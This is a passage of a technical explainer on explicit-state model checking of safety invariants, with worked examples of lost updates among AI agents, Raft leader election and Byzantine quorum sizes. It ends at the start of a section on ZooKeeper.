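# Explicit-state model checking of safety invariants for coordination among AI agents

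## What are coordination protocols and safety invariants?

Explicit-state model checking is a method for finding design errors in systems whose parts run at the same time. An engineer writes a small, exact model of the system and a condition that should always hold. A program called a model checker then visits every state the model can reach and tests the condition in each. Engineers have long used the method to check the protocols that keep groups of servers in agreement. Since 2025, researchers have also applied it to AI agents that share files, pass messages and wait for one another.

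A typical error of such agents involves a single shared file of program code. Agent A speeds up one function while agent B repairs a bug in another. Both read the file at the start, and each writes the whole file back at the end, so whichever agent writes second overwrites the other's work. No error message appears, and both agents report that they have finished. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Position* and call it a lost update, an old term from database research. Each agent acted sensibly, but the order of the reads and writes caused the error. If B had started after A finished, B would have read A's version and both edits would have survived.

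### Agents, protocols and states

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as a message, a tool call or a write to shared data. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's working memory as a text that only grows. When the agent reads a file, the contents enter this text and stay there unchanged, and the model keeps reasoning from them even if the file has since changed. The agent learns of a change only if it reads the file again or another program notifies it. As Yang and colleagues point out, the model's reasoning takes seconds or minutes, while a tool call takes milliseconds, so other agents have plenty of time to change the file between a read and the write that depends on it.

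A coordination protocol is a set of rules that determine which participant (an agent or an ordinary program) may send, receive, lock or write what, and when. For the shared file, the protocol could be as simple as taking a lock before reading and releasing it after writing. A lock is a marker that only one participant can hold at a time, and anyone else who asks for it has to wait. Larger groups need messages as well. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that designs and checks protocols for agents, describes a protocol by its agents, its shared resources (mostly locks) and its channels, which are one-way message queues, each with a fixed list of message types.

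Locks can cause deadlock, a state in which no participant can take a step although the work is unfinished. For example, if a change touches two files, each with its own lock, agent A may take the first lock and wait for the second while agent B holds the second and waits for the first. An agent can also get stuck waiting for a message that nobody will send. Xia and colleagues warn that engineers who simply "add locks" often replace one kind of failure with the other. The usual fix is for all agents to take the locks in the same order, but someone has to notice that the protocol needs this extra rule.

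A state consists of the values of all the model's variables at one moment. These include the contents of the file, the holder of each lock, the messages in transit, and each participant's position in its own instructions. If B has read the file at one moment and not at another, the system is in different states at those moments even if the file's contents are the same, because B will act differently afterwards. A step is a move from one state to the next, and an execution is a sequence of states.

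This global state is for the person analysing the system, so it doesn't matter that no participant can see it. In *A High-Level View of TLA+*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport acknowledges that some people find the idea of a global state hard to accept for distributed systems. After more than forty years of experience, he still considers it the most generally useful way to model them.

An interleaving is one order in which the steps of several concurrent participants can occur. If agents A and B both read a file before either writes its edit, the second write erases the first edit. If A reads and writes before B reads, neither edit is lost. The outcome depends on the interleaving, even though the agents and their instructions are the same in both cases.

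### Conditions that must always hold

A safety invariant is a condition on the whole system's state that must hold in every reachable state, that is, in every state that some sequence of steps from the start can produce. Three examples:

- At most one participant holds a given lock.
- No two participants have decided on different values.
- If all participants have finished, no message remains unread.

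The third example has an "if" because unread messages are normal while work continues, so it rules out only certain final states. An invariant against the lost update has the same form: if both agents have finished, the file contains both edits.

A safety invariant has to cover the whole system's state because agents can each do their own job properly and still leave the system in a bad state. Lyu and colleagues recorded such a case on a live Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run automatically managed software services). Agent A had to find every service that ran a faulty software image and restore the right image. Agent B had to set up a canary (a trial copy that would later take a small share of the live traffic) for one of these services, using whatever image the service was running. A listed the services before the canary existed, and B read the image before A had repaired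 it. Both agents reported success, but the canary ended up on the faulty image. A's closing check listed the canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident. If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have ended up on the right image.

The condition that failed in this run is roughly "if both agents have finished, the canary and the live service run the same image". It relates something A wrote to something B wrote, so neither agent's own task contains it. The agents never wrote to the same object, so a rule dividing the objects between them would not have prevented the failure.

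### Safety and liveness

Invariants only forbid things, so a group of agents that never does anything satisfies all three conditions in the list above. A liveness property instead requires that something eventually happens, for instance that the group reaches a decision. *Specification and Verification With the TLA+ Trifecta* (Konnov, Kuppe and Merz, 2022) gives both kinds of property for an algorithm that detects when a network of computers has finished its work. The safety property is that the algorithm never announces the end while any computer is still active or any message is pending. The liveness property is that the algorithm eventually announces the end once the work has finished. An algorithm that never announces anything satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property.

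The distinction between safety and liveness goes back to a 1977 paper by Lamport. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls that he wanted to generalise two properties that Robert Floyd had shown how to prove about ordinary programs: that a program gives the right result if it stops, and that it does stop. Many concurrent programs should never stop, so Lamport generalised these to what a program is allowed to do (safety) and what it must eventually do (liveness). Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later proved that any condition that is true or false of a single execution can be split into a safety part and a liveness part, and holds exactly when both parts do.

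There is a precise difference in what it takes to refute the two. Lamport (2024), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, treats executions as infinite sequences of states (a program that halts simply repeats its last state for ever) and gives these definitions:

- A property is a safety property if an execution satisfies it exactly when every finite beginning of that execution satisfies it.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite execution is the beginning of some infinite one that satisfies it.

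Suppose a log shows two agents holding the same lock at step 40. This violates the invariant that at most one agent holds the lock, and no later step can undo the violation, so a finite log is enough to show it. A log alone can't refute the liveness property that the agents eventually reach a decision, because however long they have gone without deciding, they may still decide later. A checker can look for violations of this property in a finite model, where every infinite execution must revisit a state, by searching for a loop in which the agents never decide.

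Model checkers look for deadlock in the same search that tests the invariants, because a single state is enough to recognise it, even though a failure to make progress sounds like a liveness problem. Xia and colleagues check their agents' protocols for deadlock in this way. They also check that no two agents hold the same lock at once, that no agent finishes still holding a lock, and that the channels are empty at the end, but they do not check that the agents are guaranteed to finish.

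Many engineers also check only safety properties. Lamport reports that, in practice, errors in which a system does something wrong are more numerous and harder to find than errors in which it fails to do something. His experience is with conventional software, and the balance may well be different for AI agents, which can keep exchanging messages without making progress. Passing a safety check does not rule out that failure.

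### Why tests miss these errors

An alternative to model checking is to run the agents many times and look at the results, which is enough to find some errors. In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry with no protection, and in all 20 trials one write silently replaced another. Repeated runs can reveal a fault that occurs every time, provided somebody compares the result with what the agents wrote.

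The hard errors are those that need an unusual order of events. If $n$ participants take $k$ steps each and no step ever has to wait, the number of interleavings is

$$\frac{(nk)!}{(k!)^n}.$$

Two agents with ten steps each can interleave their steps in 184,756 ways. A third agent raises the number to about 5.5 trillion. A thousand test runs cover at most a thousand of these, and they aren't a random sample, because the same model on the same machines will tend to produce similar timings. An error that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service that performs 100,000 runs a day.

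Running without failures is also weak evidence that a protocol is correct. Lamport notes that a concurrent program can run correctly for years and then begin to fail often, because a small change in the hardware, the operating system or the other programs on the machine causes executions that had never occurred before. Replacing a language model with a faster one could presumably have the same effect in a group of agents.

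A model checker covers every interleaving, including rare ones, but only for a small instance with a few participants and a few messages in transit at once. According to Lamport, it is a matter of engineering judgment whether success on the small instance justifies confidence in the full system.

### TLA+, PlusCal and TLC

Most work on agents' protocols uses the TLA+ family of tools. TLA+ is a specification language for concurrent systems that Lamport had designed by about 1995. A TLA+ model consists mainly of two formulas in ordinary logic and set theory, one for the possible initial states and one for the possible steps. Engineers' models are generally 200 to 2,000 lines long and usually describe only the critical parts of a system where concurrency matters.

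PlusCal is an algorithm notation that looks like a simple programming language, and a translator turns it into TLA+. Labels divide the algorithm into steps, and everything between one label and the next runs as a single step. Other participants can act only between steps, so putting a read and the write that depends on it under one label rules out a lost update by assumption.

TLC is the explicit-state model checker for TLA+. The user fixes a finite instance, for example four participants with at most three messages waiting at each, and TLC generates and stores the reachable states one by one, checking the invariants in each. If an invariant fails, TLC prints a counterexample, a sequence of steps from an initial state to one that violates the invariant. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) introduced TLC as a checker of invariants. Engineers had already used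 it to find errors in the protocol that keeps memory consistent across the processors of a Compaq machine. Current versions also check liveness properties.

### From written rules to language models

Explicit-state model checking suits consensus protocols, which let a group of servers agree on one value even if some of them crash. The protocol's designer writes down the rules that every server follows, such as which reply to send when it receives a given message in a given state. The model contains these rules, and programmers write the servers' code to follow them. If a search finds no violation in the model, that result also applies to the servers to the extent that their code follows the rules.

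Nobody can write down the corresponding rule for an agent. A language model chooses the agent's next action based on a long and growing text. The model may disregard an instruction, and it may choose differently given the same text. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, concludes that this randomness breaks the assumptions of classical verification. Lamport explains that TLA+ can express that every execution ends correctly but not that 99% of them do, so a TLA+ specification can't use probabilities instead.

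Someone who models an agent must therefore decide which actions the model allows. If it allows too few, the running agent may do something that the search never checked. If it allows every action, the agent in the model can write to the file without taking the lock, and hardly any useful invariant will hold. Which of the guarantees that exhaustive search gives for the model, if any, also hold for the running agents?

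## How does a model checker search every interleaving?

A model checker covers every interleaving by examining each reachable state once, rather than running each interleaving separately. This works because many interleavings pass through the same state, and what the participants can do next depends only on that state, not on the order of steps that led to it. If no reachable state violates the invariant, no interleaving does either.

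### The search

The whole method fits in about twenty lines:

```
queue := empty;  visited := empty

for each initial state s:
    if the invariant fails in s: report s and stop
    add s to visited, with no predecessor
    add s to the end of queue

while queue is not empty:
    remove the first state s from queue
    next := every state that one step can produce from s
    if next is empty and the work is unfinished in s:
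        report a deadlock, print trace(s) and stop
    for each state t in next:
        if t is not in visited:
            add t to visited, with predecessor s
            if the invariant fails in t: print trace(t) and stop
            add t to the end of queue

report "no error found"

trace(s): follow the predecessors from s back to an initial state,
          then print them in reverse order
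```

To find the next states, the checker takes each participant in turn and works out what its next instruction would do. A participant that is waiting for a lock produces no next state. A step with several possible outcomes, such as a message that the network may deliver or lose, produces one state for each outcome. The checker adds all of these states to the queue.

The search of a finite model has to end, since each state enters the queue at most once. It ends even if the participants can loop forever, because a loop only leads back to states already in the visited set.

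By default, TLC reports any state without a next state as a deadlock, even if the system has finished its work. A model therefore needs a step that lets a finished system repeat its last state. PlusCal's translator adds this step automatically.

### Two participants and one version number

The lost update is small enough to search by hand. Participants A and B share a version number x, which starts at 0. Each reads x and later writes the value it read plus one. The invariant is that x equals the number of participants that have finished.

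A state consists of the value of x, each participant's position, and the copy of x each has read. The model clears a participant's copy after its write, since nothing uses the copy again. Otherwise there would be 13 states instead of 12, because the two correct runs would end with different leftover copies. The table numbers the states in the order the search finds them if it always tries A's step before B's.

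| State | Steps from start | x | A | B | Next states | Next states with the guard described below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | about to read | about to read | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | has read 0 | about to read | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | about to read | has read 0 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | finished | about to read | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | has read 0 | has read 0 | 8, 9 | 8, 9 |
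| 6 | 2 | 1 | about to read | finished | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | finished | has read 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | finished | has read 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | has read 0 | finished | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | has read 1 | finished | 11 | 11 |
| 11 | 4 | 2 | finished | finished | none | none |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | finished | finished | none (invariant fails) | unreachable |

The search reaches state 5 twice, once from state 2 when B reads and once from state 3 when A reads. The second time, the checker finds it in the visited set and drops it. Later, the checker takes state 8 from the queue, and B writes 0 + 1, which produces state 12. Two participants have now finished but x is 1, so the invariant fails.

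The checker traces state 12 back through states 8, 5 and 2 to state 1. In forward order, the steps between these states form the counterexample: A reads 0, B reads 0, A writes 1, B writes 1. No counterexample is shorter, because the invariant holds in all ten states that the participants can reach in three steps or fewer.

Two participants with two steps each have six interleavings. In two of them, one participant finishes before the other starts, and these end correctly in state 11. The other four pass through state 5 and end in state 12.

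A common repair is to guard the write. The store accepts it only if x still has the value that the participant read. Otherwise, the participant has to read again. This changes just two rows of the table. State 8 now leads to state 4, because the store rejects B's write and B goes back to reading. State 9 leads to state 6 in the same way. No state leads to state 12 any more, so 11 states remain and the invariant holds in all of them.

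The repair works only if the store compares and writes in a single step. Otherwise, the other participant could write between the comparison and the write, and the lost update would return. The repair also relies on every accepted write increasing x. If x could go back to an earlier value, an unchanged x would no longer prove that nobody had written in the meantime.

### Why the checker remembers states

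With 12 states and six interleavings, remembering states seems to save nothing. The advantage appears as the model grows. Five participants with four steps each, none of which ever has to wait, have

$$\frac{20!}{(4!)^5} = 305{,}540{,}235{,}000$$

interleavings. Yet each participant can be in only five positions (before its first step, or after its first, second, third or fourth), so there are only $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations of positions, with 12,500 possible steps between them. A program that tried a million interleavings a second would need three and a half days, while a search through 3,125 states takes almost no time.

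The number of states can be larger than the number of combinations of positions, because a state also includes the data. A and B have nine combinations of positions but 12 states because, for example, B can hold either 0 or 1 after A finishes. The saving disappears if the model keeps a full record of what has happened, such as an agent's working memory. Interleavings that would otherwise reach the same state then reach different ones, because their records differ. Engineers therefore leave such records out of their models where they can.

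Even without histories, the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of participants, and engineers have several ways to reduce it.

### Breadth-first and depth-first search

The queue makes the search breadth-first. The checker examines all states one step from the start, then all states two steps away, and so on. It therefore first reaches each state by a shortest route, so the counterexample is as short as possible. As Yu and colleagues note, TLC guarantees this only when it runs on a single thread. With several threads, one may run ahead of the others and find a longer route first.

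A depth-first search instead continues from the state it has just found until the execution ends, then backs up to try the alternatives. It can visit the same states, but its counterexamples may contain many irrelevant steps. Suppose a third participant, C, takes ten steps that have nothing to do with x. A depth-first search that always tries C first reports a lost update of fourteen steps, ten of them C's, while the breadth-first search still reports one of four steps.

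SPIN, an explicit-state checker with roots in the early 1980s, searches depth-first. *The Model Checker SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997) explains how this helps with liveness properties, where a counterexample is a loop. A first search finds the states that would make a loop containing them a violation, and a second search starts from each of these states and checks whether it can return there. This takes at most about twice as long as a safety check and needs hardly any more memory.

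SPIN also has a breadth-first mode. According to the tool's guide, *SPIN VERIFIER's ROADMAP*, this mode finds the shortest error traces but works only for safety properties. The guide also states that the standard depth-first search goes no deeper than 10,000 steps unless the user raises the limit, and a search that hits the limit is incomplete.

Murphi, another older checker of this kind, comes from Stanford University. Engineers used it on several industrial protocols, including ones that keep processors' copies of memory consistent. In early tests by Yu and colleagues, TLC ran two to ten times slower than Murphi. Murphi compiles each model into a fast program, while TLC interprets the specification. Yu and colleagues accepted the slower speed because they wanted to check specifications in TLA+, a much richer language than Murphi's.

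### Fingerprints instead of states

The visited set can grow to hundreds of millions of entries, and each state of a realistic model may take up hundreds of bytes. TLC saves space by storing only a fingerprint of each visited state, which is a 64-bit hash of its contents. The fingerprints of 100 million states fit into 800 megabytes.

The queue still has to hold whole states, because TLC can't compute the next steps from a fingerprint. It also can't print a counterexample directly, because the predecessors in the visited set are stored only as fingerprints. According to Yu and colleagues, TLC follows the predecessors back to the start, then reruns the search along that path to recover the actual states.

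TLC moves waiting states and predecessor records to disk so that most of the memory is free for fingerprints, according to *TLC Model Checker*, a summary from the master's thesis of TLC developer Markus Kuppe. If the fingerprints also overflow, the search continues but becomes much slower. Disk storage made large searches possible early on. *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+* (Lamport, Matthews and colleagues, 2002) reports one with about 900 million distinct states.

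Fingerprints carry a small risk of collision, which happens when two different states have the same fingerprint. TLC then treats the second state as already visited and drops it, so it may never reach the states beyond it and may miss a violation among them. Collisions can't produce false alarms about an invariant, because TLC tests the invariant on the state itself.

After each complete search TLC prints an estimate of this risk. When McCauliff (2019), in *Fingerprint collision probability?*, asked on the TLA+ mailing list what the number meant, Kuppe replied with the formula

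$$\frac{d\,(g-d)}{2^{64}},$$

where $g$ is the number of states that TLC generated, including repeats, and $d$ is the number of distinct ones. The reasoning behind it is fairly simple. TLC dropped $g-d$ states as repeats. Had one of these really been new, the chance that its fingerprint matched one of the $d$ stored fingerprints by accident would have been about $d/2^{64}$.

For 10 million distinct states among 50 million generated, the formula gives about 0.00002. For 1 billion among 5 billion, it gives about 0.22, which is too high to ignore. TLC labels this estimate "optimistic" because it relies on fingerprints behaving like random numbers. TLC also prints a second estimate, based on the two closest fingerprints in the search.

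A worried engineer can repeat the search with a different seed, which changes the hash function and therefore which states might collide. Merz (2025), in *Fingerprint collision*, advised another user that if TLC then reports the same number of reachable states, one can be practically sure that it missed none.

SPIN can reduce memory use further by using only a few bits per state in a large table. This "bitstate" search covers far more states in the same memory but is more likely to skip some. SPIN's guide describes it as often a last resort, but also useful for a quick first look.

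### What "no error found" means

If TLC works correctly and empties the queue without reporting an error, the invariant holds in every reachable state of this finite model. The guarded-write model has two participants who each make one update. The search didn't cover a third participant or a store that crashes halfway through.

A bound can also be less obvious than a limit on the number of participants. Konnov and colleagues modeled a termination-detection algorithm in which nodes may send any number of messages, so they told TLC not to continue from any state with more than three messages waiting at one node. With four nodes, this leaves 4,097 states. Each node is either active or idle and has zero to three waiting messages, which gives $8^4 = 4{,}096$ combinations, and in one more state the algorithm has announced termination. This search would miss an error that needs a much longer backlog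 of messages.

The result also depends on the size of the steps. If the PlusCal labels put each read and its write in a single step, the model of A and B would have only four states and no violation.

A model can also pass the invariant check without getting anything done. If a mistake in the guard made the store reject every write, A and B would retry forever without violating the invariant. The deadlock test wouldn't catch this, because A and B could always take another step. One way to catch the mistake is to run the checker on a claim that should be false, such as "x never reaches 2". If the checker finds no counterexample, the model is broken.

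Planting an error is another useful test. When Konnov and colleagues removed the condition that only active nodes may send messages, TLC promptly printed an execution in which an idle node sends a message after the algorithm has reported termination.

For models that are too large to search completely, TLC has a simulation mode, which follows randomly chosen executions one after another. A simulation that finds no error is much weaker evidence of safety than a complete search that finds none. *TLC simulation mode*, a 2026 message to the TLA+ mailing list, reports a finding by Igor Konnov, who develops and tests TLA+ tools, that even long simulations do not find bugs reliably. Random executions all start from the same place, so much of the simulation is spent revisiting the same early states. In the unguarded model of A and B, where the error is close to the start, a random walk finds it half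 the time. An error that depends on twenty particular choices in a row could easily take a million walks to find.

Only a proof covers every number of participants, but until recently a proof took so much more work that most engineers settled for checking a finite model. In *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026), the software engineer Andrew Helwer says he thinks this trade-off may no longer hold. According to Helwer, automated provers improved so much in summer 2026 that an engineer can now pay for a decent chance of a machine-written proof. Helwer still sees a use for exhaustive search, partly because ordinary engineers can understand it and even write their own checker, whereas machine-written proofs tend to be incomprehensible.

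### Errors in the checkers themselves

Model checkers, like other programs, have bugs. When a checker reports a counterexample, anyone can verify it by going through its steps, as with the four steps of the lost update. A report of "no error found" comes with no such evidence, so a bug that makes the checker skip states or evaluate the invariant incorrectly can remain hidden for years.

Researchers look for such bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing exposed wrong verdicts in major commercial tools that companies trust when approving hardware designs, though it also expresses some doubt about how dangerous such bugs are. For TLC, *TLA+ Validation Test Suite Now Available* (2025) announced a test suite of automatically generated specifications, which also compares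 TLC's results with those of a second checker, Apalache. The chip maker NVIDIA developed the suite so that car manufacturers could rely on TLC in safety-critical work.

Unlike TLC, Apalache translates all executions up to a chosen length into one large set of logical constraints and uses a solver to check whether any execution violates the invariant. If the two tools give different results, usually at least one of them is wrong.

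*Who checks the model checkers?* (Konnov, December 2026) presents FuzzTLA, the largest such comparison so far. The TLA+ Foundation supported the work, which was partly motivated by a wave of new checkers that people had written with AI and offered as replacements for TLC. FuzzTLA turns random bytes into small TLA+ specifications, runs both checkers on each one and compares the verdicts. It then slightly alters the most interesting specifications and tries again.

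FuzzTLA uses two further techniques that can find mistakes both checkers share. It rewrites a specification into an equivalent one and tests whether the verdict stays the same. It also builds some specifications from a random graph of states, and the graph determines in advance which invariants should fail.

In more than 90 rounds of testing, FuzzTLA tried about 20 million specifications and produced 110 findings. Most were crashes, misleading error codes, slow runs and similar faults, but 22 were incorrect verdicts: 17 in Apalache, four in TLC and one in Manyan, one of the new checkers. These numbers can't be used to rank the tools, because Konnov tested Manyan in only a few rounds and a count of distinct bugs doesn't measure how often each one would affect a real specification.

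The bugs that Konnov describes mostly concern unusual corners of the language:

- Apalache's preprocessor rounded the result of an integer division towards zero, while TLA+ rounds down. For −7 divided by 2, the first rule gives −3 and the second −4.
- Both checkers mishandled certain combinations of temporal operators, the symbols that express "always" and "eventually". Nobody would write these formulas by hand, but a program that translates another language into TLA+ might well produce them.
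- Both had trouble with functions on the empty set. There is exactly one such function, the empty one, but Apalache treated a set that contained it as having no members. This removed some of the initial states, and Apalache then missed violations that started from them. TLC had a different bug, which made it treat two equal sets of functions as different.

The last of these is the most worrying kind for anyone who relies on exhaustive search, because Apalache reported success without checking part of the model. Still, TLC gave only four incorrect verdicts after 20 million deliberately strange specifications. That is fairly reassuring for ordinary models, which mostly use whole numbers, short lists and simple conditions.

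For an important protocol, an engineer can run both TLC and Apalache on the same model. Their methods have little in common, so the same search error is unlikely to occur in both. But they normally use the same parser to read the specification, and a bug in it could make both results wrong. FuzzTLA found four bugs in this parser, though none led to an incorrect verdict.

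## How is a consensus protocol checked?

Research on consensus protocols began with aircraft. According to *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), an account of the computer scientist Nancy Lynch's work, Leslie Lamport, Marshall Pease and Robert Shostak wanted computers to agree on an altimeter reading when one of the altimeters might be faulty. A correct protocol has to meet three conditions:

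- Agreement: no two working participants decide on different values.
- Validity: the value they decide on is one that some participant proposed.
- Termination: every working participant eventually decides.

Of the three consensus properties, agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property. Any two are easy to satisfy without the other. For example, participants who always decide on zero satisfy agreement and termination, but they violate validity because they ignore what anyone proposed.

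Systems rarely need to agree on only one decision. A database, for example, has to process a long series of commands, and all its copies have to process them in the same order. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes the usual solution, a replicated state machine. Each server keeps a log of commands, the consensus protocol makes the logs match, and each server then executes its log in order. The copies stay identical because the service is deterministic, meaning that the same commands in the same order always give the same results.

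The protocol's model is nondeterministic, so it has more than one execution to check. Each server follows fixed rules and always gives the same reply to a given message in a given state, but those rules don't determine which message arrives next, whether the network loses it, when a timer runs out or which server crashes. In the Raft model described below, if three different messages are in transit and there is no leader yet, at least 15 next steps are possible. Any of the three messages can arrive, be lost or be duplicated, and any of the three servers can time out or restart.

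### A model of Raft's leader election

Raft is a widely used consensus protocol that Ongaro and Ousterhout designed to be easy to understand. One server, the leader, records commands in order in its log, and the other servers copy that log. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each starting with an election. If the leader fails, another server starts a new term and requests votes.

Ongaro (2014), in *raft*, specified the protocol in about 470 lines of TLA+. The election alone needs much less. In a simplified version with three servers, A, B and C, each server has four variables:

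- its term, the highest term number it has seen
- its role, which is follower, candidate or leader
- its vote, the candidate it has voted for in this term, if any
- the set of servers whose votes it has received

A fifth variable holds the messages in transit. They have no order, so any of them can arrive next. The possible steps are:

- Time out: a follower or candidate raises its term by one, becomes a candidate and votes for itself.
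- Request a vote: a candidate sends another server a request that includes its term.
- Grant a vote: a server that receives a request from a higher term first moves to that term, becomes a follower and clears its old vote. It then votes for the candidate if their terms match and it hasn't voted for anyone else in this term.
- Count a vote: the candidate receives the reply and adds the voter to its set.
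- Become leader: a candidate with votes from two of the three servers takes over.
- Restart: a server comes back as a follower. It keeps its term and its vote, which are on disk, and loses the rest.
- Lose or duplicate a message: the network does this to any message in transit.

The votes are a set of servers rather than a number, so a duplicated reply can't count twice. In Ongaro's full specification, voters also compare logs, and a candidate sends itself a message to request its own vote.

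The model has no clock. A real server waits before it times out, but a server in the model can time out at any moment. This makes the model an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. If no order of timeouts in the model leads to a violation, no setting of the real timers can cause one either.

The invariant is that each term has at most one leader. Checking only that no two servers lead the same term at the same moment would miss the case where A wins term 2 and restarts as a follower, and B then wins term 2 as well. Ongaro's specification therefore keeps a record of every successful election, which a real server would not need. The invariant is then that no two elections in the record have the same term but different winners.

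The published Raft specification needs changes before TLC can check it. Davis (2024) pointed out on the TLA+ mailing list, in *Model-checking the Raft spec*, that the file contains no invariants and that its state space appears to be infinite. Terms can increase forever, and the network can keep duplicating messages. Whoever runs the search has to add the invariant and set bounds, such as at most three terms and two copies of each message.

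### Why two majorities protect the election

Suppose A and B both won term 2. Each needed votes from two of the three servers, so at least one server voted for both, which the rule for granting votes forbids.

The same argument works for any number of servers. Two majorities together have more members than there are servers, so they must share at least one server. A group large enough to make a decision is called a quorum. According to a comment in Ongaro's specification, the only property of quorums that matters is that they overlap.

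The argument depends on the premise that no server votes twice in the same term. A search tests whether the rules guarantee this when messages arrive late and servers restart during an election.

### Two leaders in one term

We now change one line of the model so that a restarting server also loses its vote. All three servers start as followers in term 1, and none has voted yet.

| Step | What happens | Winners of term 2 | C's recorded vote |
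|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A times out, enters term 2 and votes for itself | none | none |
| 2 | B times out, enters term 2 and votes for itself | none | none |
| 3 | A requests C's vote | none | none |
| 4 | C enters term 2 and votes for A | none | A |
| 5 | A counts C's vote | none | A |
| 6 | A becomes leader | A | A |
| 7 | C restarts and loses its vote | A | none |
| 8 | B requests C's vote | A | none |
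| 9 | C votes for B | A | B |
| 10 | B counts C's vote | A | B |
| 11 | B becomes leader | A and B | B |

No counterexample is shorter, because each winner needs five steps (a timeout, a request, a vote, a count and the takeover) and the second can't win without a restart. Other counterexamples have the same length. For example, B could time out after A has won.

Because A and B are both leaders in term 2, they can now give different commands the same log position. Raft treats two log entries with the same position and term as the same command, so the servers cannot detect the difference.

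A Raft server must write its vote to disk before it replies. MIT lecture notes explain that otherwise it could crash, forget its vote and vote again in the same term. Developers of Apache Ignite, a distributed database, describe nearly the same sequence in a bug report. Lim's *finding bugs in raft implementations* reports a double vote in running code, where a timing error in HashiCorp's version of Raft made a server lose track of its vote, and two leaders won term 286 about three milliseconds apart.

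Safe elections don't yet make the logs safe. Raft's main invariant is that if one server has executed a command at some position in the log, no other server ever executes a different command there. One might expect a command to be safe once a majority has stored it, but Ongaro and Ousterhout give a counterexample with five servers, A to E:

1. A leads term 2, stores a new command on itself and B, and crashes.
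2. E wins term 3 with votes from C and D, writes a different command at the same position in its own log, and crashes.
3. A returns, wins another election and copies its old command to C. Three of the five servers now have it.
4. A crashes again. E wins with votes from B, C and D, because its last entry has a later term than theirs, and overwrites the command.

If A had executed the command after step 3, the servers would now disagree. In Raft, a leader therefore treats commands from earlier terms as final only after a majority of servers has stored a command from the leader's own term. This case would be hard to find by testing because it requires three crashes and four elections in the right order.

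### Participants that may send anything

Raft assumes that a faulty server stops, but a Byzantine participant can do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different participants. The name comes from a paper by Lamport, Pease and Shostak about generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors. *Starting a Dialog between Model Checking and Fault-tolerant Distributed Algorithms* (2012) lists power cuts, bad connections and flipped bits in memory as other causes of Byzantine behavior.

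Nobody can write down the rules that a faulty participant follows, but a model can omit them because the other participants see only that participant's messages. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) therefore models only the correct participants step by step and represents the faulty ones by the messages they might send.

The simplest way to model a faulty participant in an explicit-state model is to add a step in which it sends any message from a finite list to anyone. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system for supervising AI agents on large computer clusters. Its coordinators run a Byzantine consensus protocol called Tendermint, and a TLA+ model of about 230 lines covers one round of decisions, known as a height. In this model, the initial state instead contains every message that the faulty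 coordinators will ever send. TLC starts from every such set of messages that the model allows, so it also covers an attacker who reacts to what the others do, because whatever that attacker ends up sending is one of the sets.

The model has two kinds of faulty coordinator. The first may sign anything, including two votes for the same slot. The second signs at most one vote per slot but ignores the commitments it made in earlier rounds. The second kind is weaker, and is more like a server that has lost part of its memory than an attacker.

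A Byzantine participant controls only its own messages and computations, so C can lie about its own vote but can't forge A's. Real systems usually prevent forgery with digital signatures, and modelers usually assume that the signatures work.

The agreement condition can also only cover honest participants, because a liar can announce any decision. *Holistic Verification of Blockchain Consensus* (2022) states it for a choice between 0 and 1: if one correct process decides on a value, no correct process decides on the other.

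### Why one liar needs three honest participants

With three participants, a Byzantine C can deliberately vote for both A and B, as the restarted server did by accident, and give each a majority. The two majorities still overlap, but the only member they share may be Byzantine.

Two conditions determine how many participants are required. Let $N$ be the number of participants, $f$ the largest number that may be faulty, and $q$ the size of a quorum.

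The faulty participants may stay silent, and nobody can tell a silent participant from a slow one. The others must be able to continue without them, so

$$q \le N - f.$$

Two quorums share at least $2q - N$ members. At least one of these has to be honest, so

$$2q - N \ge f + 1.$$

Putting the largest allowed quorum, $q = N - f$, into the second condition gives $N - 2f \ge f + 1$, or

$$N \ge 3f + 1.$$

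If one participant may lie, the group needs four participants and quorums of three. Any two quorums then share at least two members, at least one of whom is honest.

If participants can only crash, two quorums need to share only one member, because no participant votes twice. The second condition becomes $2q - N \ge 1$, which gives $N \ge 2f + 1$. A Raft group of five servers can therefore keep working after losing two, while a Byzantine protocol needs seven participants to tolerate two faulty ones.

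The number of participants needed to tolerate a given number of faults depends on the task and the kind of fault. *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012) checked versions of a basic broadcast algorithm, a building block of many consensus protocols. The version for Byzantine faults needs more than three times as many participants as faults. If faulty participants only fail to send some messages, more than twice as many are enough, and for clean crashes, one surviving participant is enough.

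### Checking ZooKeeper's protocol

ZooKeeper is a service that other distributed systems use to store their configuration, track their members and coordinate their work. Its servers use a protocol called Zab to stay in agreement. *Leveraging TLA+ Specifications to Improve the Reliability of the ZooKeeper Coordination Service* (Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) models Zab in TLA+ from its published description and checks the model with TLC.

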